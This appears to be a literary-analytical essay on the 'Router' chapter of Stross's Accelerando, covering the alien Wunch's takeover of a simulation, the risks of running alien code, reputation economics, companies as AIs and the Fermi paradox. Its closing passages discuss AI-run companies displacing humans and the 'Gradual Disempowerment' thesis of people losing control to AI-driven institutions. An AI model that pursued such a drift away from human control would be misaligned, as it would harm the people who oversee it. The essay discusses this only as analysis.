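Glashwiecz begins by telling the lobster that the crew have lied. The two agree to trade answers on credit, and he reveals that Earth has several intelligent species, some of them artificial, and that the lobsters there wanted to get away from humans. The costumes and the palace were meant to hide this kind of information. The lobster replies that the Wunch like to buy species. They suffer from an "unbearable yearning to be not-what-we-are" and want the bodies and all the thoughts of other beings. Glashwiecz, who had planned to strip the aliens for parts, treats this as a licensing question and proposes a lease. When he asks why they want to be human, he gets two more untranslatable concepts and "God told us to," which he takes on trust. He then asks to see the lobster's true form.

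It eats him, and a copy of Pamela with claws for hands climbs out of the shell. The Wunch have evidently taken her from the lawyer's memories, along with some of his vocabulary, since she screeches about equity and a seat on the board as she advances on Pierre. His pistol, an accurate period piece, fails to fire the first time because he has not wound it. When it does fire, her wound closes within seconds. He then kills her with his sword, which is possible because the Wunch have altered the physics model to make injuries real, including their own. Stross does not explain why the bullet didn't kill her.

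Stross doesn't show exactly how the Wunch got control of the simulation's physics. They most likely used Glashwiecz's borrowed keys, since these gave him some power over the simulation and its realism rises abruptly as the lobster seizes him. The keys were old permissions on a family pet, and Amber had left them valid while her mother was suing her.

The technical precautions worked better. Nobody had loaded the alien program, so the attackers had no foothold in the crew's minds. Su Ang could still cut the incoming link and filter out the rest of the invasion, which left only an advance party to fight. As far as Stross shows, the Wunch never got out of the palace and its grounds. The costume drama also helped, though nobody had planned it that way. Boris had noticed during the audience that the visitors might take the overdone physics for reality, and they did fight as though they were in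 a real place. They concentrated on making bodies vulnerable and never learned to multiply themselves the way Pierre and Boris do. Pierre wonders whether the Wunch already count the crew as concept #1.

### Was the warning true?

The crew were right that the Wunch are predators of limited ability. But in his LessWrong comment, Stross listed them among the beings who "inherently out-compete us." This is hard to reconcile with the defeat of their invasion by two men with swords, or with Amber's tricking a second group of them in "Nightfall". He may have meant that they thrive in conditions where humans die out.

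Amber had less reason to dismiss what the Wunch said about the network. In "Nightfall" the crew go through the router, and software corporations seize them on arrival and use them as currency. Most of the Wunch's warning about death nearly comes true. They were wrong about the culprits, however, because the great minds who built the place have gone. Su Ang finds only "lesser sapients" picking over the wreckage, including more of the Wunch, who eat Donna's ghost the first couple of times she meets them. We never learn what would happen to someone who traded with a truly superhuman mind.

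The Wunch had an obvious motive for their warning, since it would discourage customers from going elsewhere. Once Amber spotted that motive, she stopped considering that the warning might still be accurate. She was far less suspicious of the stranger two hundred light-years away who sent the tip about the Wunch. She took the tip as a sign of goodwill at the other end of the wormhole and used it to argue for making the jump, though a rival trader could have sent the same tip.

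### Running a stranger's program

Stories about dangerous programs from space go back at least to *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot. *Dani Zweig's Belated Reviews* describes the message as a very complex program, the design for a computer to run it, and a body of data. Scientists build the computer, which gives them instructions for creating a human being to serve as its interface. According to SF Encyclopedia's *A for Andromeda*, the computer controls this woman, Andromeda, while offers of weapons and biological miracles tempt the government into exploiting them both. The scientist Fleming, who has distrusted the project, wrecks the machine. Andromeda, free of its influence, destroys the only copies of the message.

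Hoyle's aliens send plans for the hardware, while Stross's use hardware that humans have already described to them. Stross's program is also much less powerful. It never takes control of anyone, and the harm it does comes from what it fails to translate. Yet Amber is careful with the code from the start and is still attacked, whereas Hoyle's scientists build the hardware before they worry about the danger. In both stories, people who expect to profit from the aliens override those who want to keep the aliens contained.

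Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argued that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty, but they still strongly encouraged people to read one. Garrett, who chairs the SETI (search for extraterrestrial intelligence) committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, thinks the more immediate dangers are human ones, such as misreading a harmless message or acting on a bad decoding. He considers running instructions that nobody understands a more speculative risk. He wants scientists to share their data openly, and doubts that they could contain a strong signal anyway, because any well-equipped observatory could record it. Andromeda's solution would probably fail for that reason. Garrett also points out that large companies could decode a signal for profit without having to tell anyone, which is similar to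 what Amber's expedition does.

Garrett led the group that drafted the current rules, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026). The declaration calls on discoverers to report a confirmed detection promptly and openly, including any information it contains, and to send no reply before international consultation. It has no specific rule about running software found in a message, although the Academy plans to add further guidelines. In the story, those in charge tell the public that the signal came from much farther away than it did, because they fear a panic about aliens nearby. Amber then answers the signal without consulting anyone at home.

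## Trade, bandwidth and living companies

Amber can visit the aliens without asking anyone's permission because she funds the expedition herself, largely by borrowing against her father's reputation. Manfred spent years giving inventions away, and in "Router" markets trade the goodwill this earned him. Amber borrows against a rating of how far people trust him, and strangers "bend over backward" to help her. She also owns a hundred billion tons of rock in low orbit around Jupiter. Stross writes that its kinetic energy would power northern Europe for a century, which is a low estimate. At the orbital speed of the moon Amalthea, the rock would have about 3.5 × 10²² joules, enough to meet more than half of the world's energy needs for a century at the present rate of consumption.

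A reputation is useful only where people keep track of it. Most of the passengers hold shares in the expedition's company. The journalist Donna does not, but Boris tells her that her credibility rating will rise when she gets home, assuming that people there still use "distributed trust markets" to judge business partners. Amber's revived Scots law lets defendants clear themselves by compurgation, the medieval practice of finding enough people to swear to their honesty. Pierre cannot use it against the lawyer Glashwiecz because no recognized reputation server exists within three light-years.

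In "Curator", the seventh chapter of the novel, Amber returns to find that the copy of her who stayed at home went bankrupt and died, and that this copy's son is claiming years of child support from her. Copies are liable for each other's debts, so that nobody can escape bankruptcy by dying temporarily. Interest is also calculated by the clocks at home, so that debtors cannot profit from the slower clocks of a fast ship. The economist Paul Krugman had proposed much the same rule for goods in transit in "The Theory of Interstellar Trade", a half-joking 1978 paper. Time dilation would have saved Amber less than a year of interest. Her long absence hurt her finances far more, and Stross's figure of twenty-eight years for it looks too low. The ship spent seven years going out and at least eight in orbit, and at a tenth of the speed of light it would need about thirty more to get home.

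### Companies that can sue

Manfred also helped to create the companies that Amber deals with. In "Troubadour", the second story, he plans to "set the companies free". *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021), an article on the novel's economics, describes Manfred's design as a network of companies without staff, in which software does the central planning that communist states did badly. By the time of the voyage, most companies are programs. Amber explains in "Nightfall" that people give artificial intelligences (AIs) companies so that the AIs become legal entities. Her court has heard a case against a partly conscious pyramid scheme that was converting every other mind near Jupiter to its beliefs.

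This is her reason for turning trial by combat into a trading contest. She tells Pierre that such a trial is meant to find out which party serves society better, and for companies that means trading efficiently. Pierre had expected to load fencing software and stab the lawyer, Glashwiecz, but he only has to out-trade him. Glashwiecz must win before he can make his formal claim.

The rule discourages frivolous lawsuits, as Amber intends, but also good ones. Skill at trading with aliens has no bearing on whether Amber owes anybody money, and a small creditor with an excellent case would lose to a rich debtor. The lawyer Glashwiecz, who is not neutral, thinks the rule gives her society a major advantage in the short run but will cripple it if she keeps it too long. He doesn't say why, but investors might reasonably avoid a country where only the strong can enforce a contract. The Wunch eat Glashwiecz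 before either side wins the contest.

### Pierre's market and the aliens' money

Pierre enters the contest with a market of small companies. Each is a cellular automaton, a program built from simple cells that respond to their neighbors, and each holds a separate portion of the crew's intellectual property. Presumably this limits what a dishonest customer can steal. The companies post offers in a shared space, which Pierre calls a souk, and he advertises it through the router to anyone listening. He wants to be first because he expects Glashwiecz to undercut him. The market receives two messages but, as far as Stross shows, makes no sales.

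Pierre finds at least two currencies in use on the network. They buy bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry per second) and priority over other traffic. Both currencies lose value with distance, and it looks to Pierre as though somebody invented money here to encourage the building of long links.

Suppose a coin loses a tenth of its value at every hop from one router to the next. After seven hops, less than half is left. A trader who opens a direct link replaces seven losses with one and can keep some of the difference, so the currency gives traders a reason to build links. But a discount for distance can arise without anybody planning it, as it did with private banknotes before the American Civil War. They usually traded for less the farther they were from the issuing bank, because somebody had to carry them back to exchange them for coin.

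### Taking things apart and giving them away

Glashwiecz has a simpler business plan. Drunk in the bar, he tells Donna about a factory near Barcelona that ran a disassembly line. Workers stripped the disks, memory and processors from new servers and threw away the boxes. The manufacturer charged so much for spare parts that the factory made a profit and won an award. It closed when computers stopped improving and the market collapsed. Glashwiecz still considers disassembly, or "production line cannibalism", the future of industry, and he plans to do the same to the aliens.

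The factory profited from someone else's pricing mistake. It made nothing new, and all the work of assembling the servers was wasted. Boris accuses the Wunch of playing this sort of negative-sum game, and the lawyer, who hopes to strip the Wunch for parts, is playing it too.

The opposite in Stross's novel is "agalmic" trade. Marszalski traces the word to an essay by Robert Levin, who defined agalmics as the study and practice of producing and allocating "non-scarce goods". Levin's example was free software, where a programmer who gives away the code gains users who report bugs, and the users gain a program. The word appears once in "Router", when Amber calls the stranger's free warning about the Wunch a sign of an "agalmic willingness" to help.

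Information suits this kind of giving because the giver keeps it. The Wunch could have copied human bodies and thoughts with almost no loss to the crew, and Glashwiecz was ready to lease them the rights. Their trade is negative-sum because they destroy the person they copy. Amber's position is also less pure than her praise of giving suggests. She has turned the gratitude her father earned into collateral, and Pierre's companies sell intellectual property in the ordinary way.

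### From 10³³ to 10⁴² MIPS

Industry in the solar system also comes to depend on disassembly. In the first bulletin, Stross explains that the solar system's computing power has reached a limit, because almost all its matter lies out of reach beneath the planets' crusts. It can grow further only if the planets are taken apart. By the second bulletin, robots are mining Mercury and the total has reached 10³³ MIPS. By the fourth, after what Stross calls "the great disassembly", it is 10⁴², although the shells of processors around the Sun contain barely a thousandth of the planets' mass.

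Sunlight cannot support much more growth of this kind. If every instruction erases one bit, 10⁴² MIPS means 10⁴⁸ erasures a second. The nested shells of a Matrioshka brain can use the same energy repeatedly, but the temperature of the outermost shell limits how many bits they can erase in total. In "Nightfall" Amber says the outer shells are as cold as liquid nitrogen. At that temperature, all the Sun's light could power about 5 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, half of what Stross's figure requires. His figure is therefore close to the limit for ordinary computers, though machines that rarely erase anything could exceed it. The limit fits the title of the last bulletin, which places the solar system on the "downslope" of accelerating progress.

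In the third bulletin, eight out of ten people have joined the change, and the rest live in gated communities and hill forts. By the fourth, these holdouts are cut off behind their own firewalls, "mistaking acceleration for collapse", while clouds of tiny machines remove the last traces of cities from most of Europe and the coasts of North America. Nobody has attacked the holdouts yet. In "Nightfall", though, the uploads want more matter, and Earth's inhabitants make poor use of the silicon beneath their feet. By "Elector", the eighth chapter, the shells have blocked so much sunlight that plants are starving, and everyone who can is trying to leave for Saturn.

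Amber's little state does better than other outsiders for a time because it can sell access to the router. The fast minds near the Sun remember her ship and begin negotiating for that access. The other outsiders have only the ground they live on, which the fast minds also want.

### Why great minds stay at home

Pierre bases his answer to the Fermi paradox, the question of why no aliens have visited us, on his measurements of the router. Its four wormholes together carry about a trillion times as much data as the ship's link to Jupiter, but he considers that capacity tiny compared with the minds at the other end. A mind that has turned its whole solar system into computers could no more move through a wormhole than a human could download into a fruit fly. No ship could carry enough hardware for it to travel that way either.

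The story gives enough figures for a rough check of the fruit fly comparison, which is, if anything, generous. A visitor takes about two days to arrive over the beam from home. If a person with a simulated body and surroundings takes 10¹⁸ bits, as Moravec estimates, the beam carries about 6 × 10¹² bits a second and the router 6 × 10²⁴. One person would pass through the router in a fifth of a microsecond. The shells in the fourth bulletin could store around 10⁵⁰ bits at one bit per atom, the figure Stross gives in "Curator". Sending that much data through the router would take tens of millions of times the present age of the universe.

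Distance is another deterrent. Pierre says in "Nightfall" that anyone who moves too far away takes ages to catch up on the gossip. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a half-hour delay would feel like fifty-seven years, and a message to a star four light-years away would seem to take four million years to arrive.

Pierre explains well why a whole Matrioshka brain would stay at home. But the paradox also covers anything such a brain might send, and he has just shown that the router can pass a human-sized mind almost instantly. Boris raises this objection when he asks where the visitors have been throughout history. The crew, who are small agents of a much larger civilization, have traveled, and the Wunch travel too.

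One reply, which nobody aboard makes, is that the network does not reach Earth. A traveler who arrives at Hyundai as data still has three light-years to go and needs a ship, or at least a computer to live in. That would explain why the Wunch wait for newcomers near the router. But the reply fails if anything at the far end can build things, and the routers evidently can, since Sirhan says in "Elector" that they copy themselves. Each one draws energy and material from its brown dwarf and sends copies to other brown dwarfs. At a tenth of the speed of light, machines like these could cross the galaxy in about a million years, plus the time they spend copying themselves. Somebody's machines have already come within three light-years of Earth, which leaves the question of why they stopped there.

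A single civilization that behaved differently would also disprove Pierre's argument, and Stross later supplies a candidate. Manfred reports waste heat and missing metals across a supercluster of galaxies, as though somebody had been mining the stars. "They did get out and go places," he says. His colleague Sameena thinks the evidence is thin. The candidate is also far outside our galaxy, so it does little to explain the silence nearby, but it suggests that bandwidth need not keep every civilization at home.

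Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, who had invented the Matrioshka brain, offered a related explanation in a 2006 paper on the failure to find alien signals, "Galactic gradients, postbiological evolution and the apparent failure of SETI". They too assumed that advanced civilizations care most about computing. But computing takes less energy in the cold, so they expected these civilizations to migrate toward the outer parts of the galaxy, unlike Pierre's great minds, which cannot move. Both explanations depend on nearly everyone wanting the same thing for billions of years, but Ćirković and Bradbury at least gave astronomers a place to search, the outer galaxy.

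### Beyond the router

In "Nightfall" (2003), the crew arrive at the edge of a Matrioshka brain, in a region half a light-hour across with four hundred times the mass of the Earth. Its builders did stay at home, as Pierre argued, but only the companies that seized the crew as currency are left to run it. "We came in through the coin slot," Pierre explains to Amber, whose captors had told her that humanity was extinct.

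Minds from elsewhere are scarce because nobody there can produce a new species, which makes them useful as currency. But they are easy to copy, and only an expert can tell a real one from a fake. To help Amber escape, Sadeq builds a simulated Iranian city full of mindless figures. A group of Wunch move into the bodies, and Amber trades the counterfeit to her captors as an entire human civilization. The Slug, a company hiding from its creditors, arranges the power for the voyage home in return for a place on the ship.

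Amber and Pierre then try to work out what happened to the builders. She sees companies as procedures for allocating scarce resources, and says that if you don't get out of their way, "they'll reallocate you." Pierre imagines a young civilization joining the network, dazzled by foreign luxuries and spending its own minds to buy them, until only the companies are left. Amber adds that an early predatory company may have built the routers and put them around brown dwarfs to attract civilizations advanced enough to find one but still naive enough to cheat.

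They agree that this is speculation. It would explain why the machines stopped three light-years from Earth, but their only evidence is one ruin and one bankrupt company. Sirhan later thinks the same network may be an accident of evolution.

### Economics 2.0

The novel calls the system that replaces human business Economics 2.0, though Stross does not use the name in "Router". He introduces it in "Curator" as a set of resource-allocation programs so superior that capitalism collapses. Money lets people trade without swapping goods directly. Economics 2.0 apparently does without money by calculating with every participant's desires and the value each places on an experience. Aineko considers all such deals untrustworthy.

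People cannot take part in Economics 2.0 and remain people. Sirhan explains that the necessary upgrades replace a person's continuous awareness with a record of bids and requests between programs. Ordinary uploads can copy themselves and run faster, but their labor is worth less and less. Retraining doesn't help, he says, because "You can't retrain as a seagull". Amber recognizes in this what she saw beyond the router, yet she has brought a piece of it home. By "Elector", the Slug's arrival has started an arms race that is making Economics 2.0 obsolete.

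Marszalski rightly calls this future dystopian, but he also writes that energy and computing power are no longer scarce in it. Pierre finds the opposite beyond the router, where bandwidth and matter are scarce enough to kill for. Manfred promises early on that resource allocation will stop being a problem within a decade, but it remains one because the new minds want far more than the old ones did.

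### Companies as slow AIs

Stross applied the idea to present-day companies in "Dude, you broke the future!", a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He argued that companies are already a slow kind of AI because they pursue their own goals, such as revenue, regardless of what the people inside them want. The companies in "Router" are faster and have no people inside them.

In his 2009 essay "The Singularity Is Here", the cultural theorist Steven Shaviro had similarly read the novel as a picture of the finance capitalism we already have. That reading fits Amber's credit and Pierre's souk very well. It is less helpful with the physical limits, because a change in ownership would not widen a wormhole.

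*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* offers the novel to people who expect "something like a regular economy" to survive the rise of AI. The early chapters fit that expectation, but the regular economy collapses in "Curator". Stross, posting as cstross on Hacker News in May 2026, told readers never to believe that the book is techno-optimistic or pro-AI. He wrote that by the end humanity is extinct, "surviving only as simulations/memories recalled by something arguably not alive." This is a little hard to reconcile with the opening of the last chapter, where children play in a space habitat that he describes as a place where human beings live. Perhaps he doesn't count people as surviving humans if machines can rebuild them in a minute.

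The closest match in recent AI research is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could drift away from human interests even if no AI tries to seize power. Sirhan's account of uploads whose labor keeps losing value describes the economic part of this process. Stross's companies, however, are conscious predators that hunt Amber across the solar system for her debts. The paper instead describes how people could lose control to institutions that still look familiar and have no minds of their own, which would make it harder to notice when to resist.
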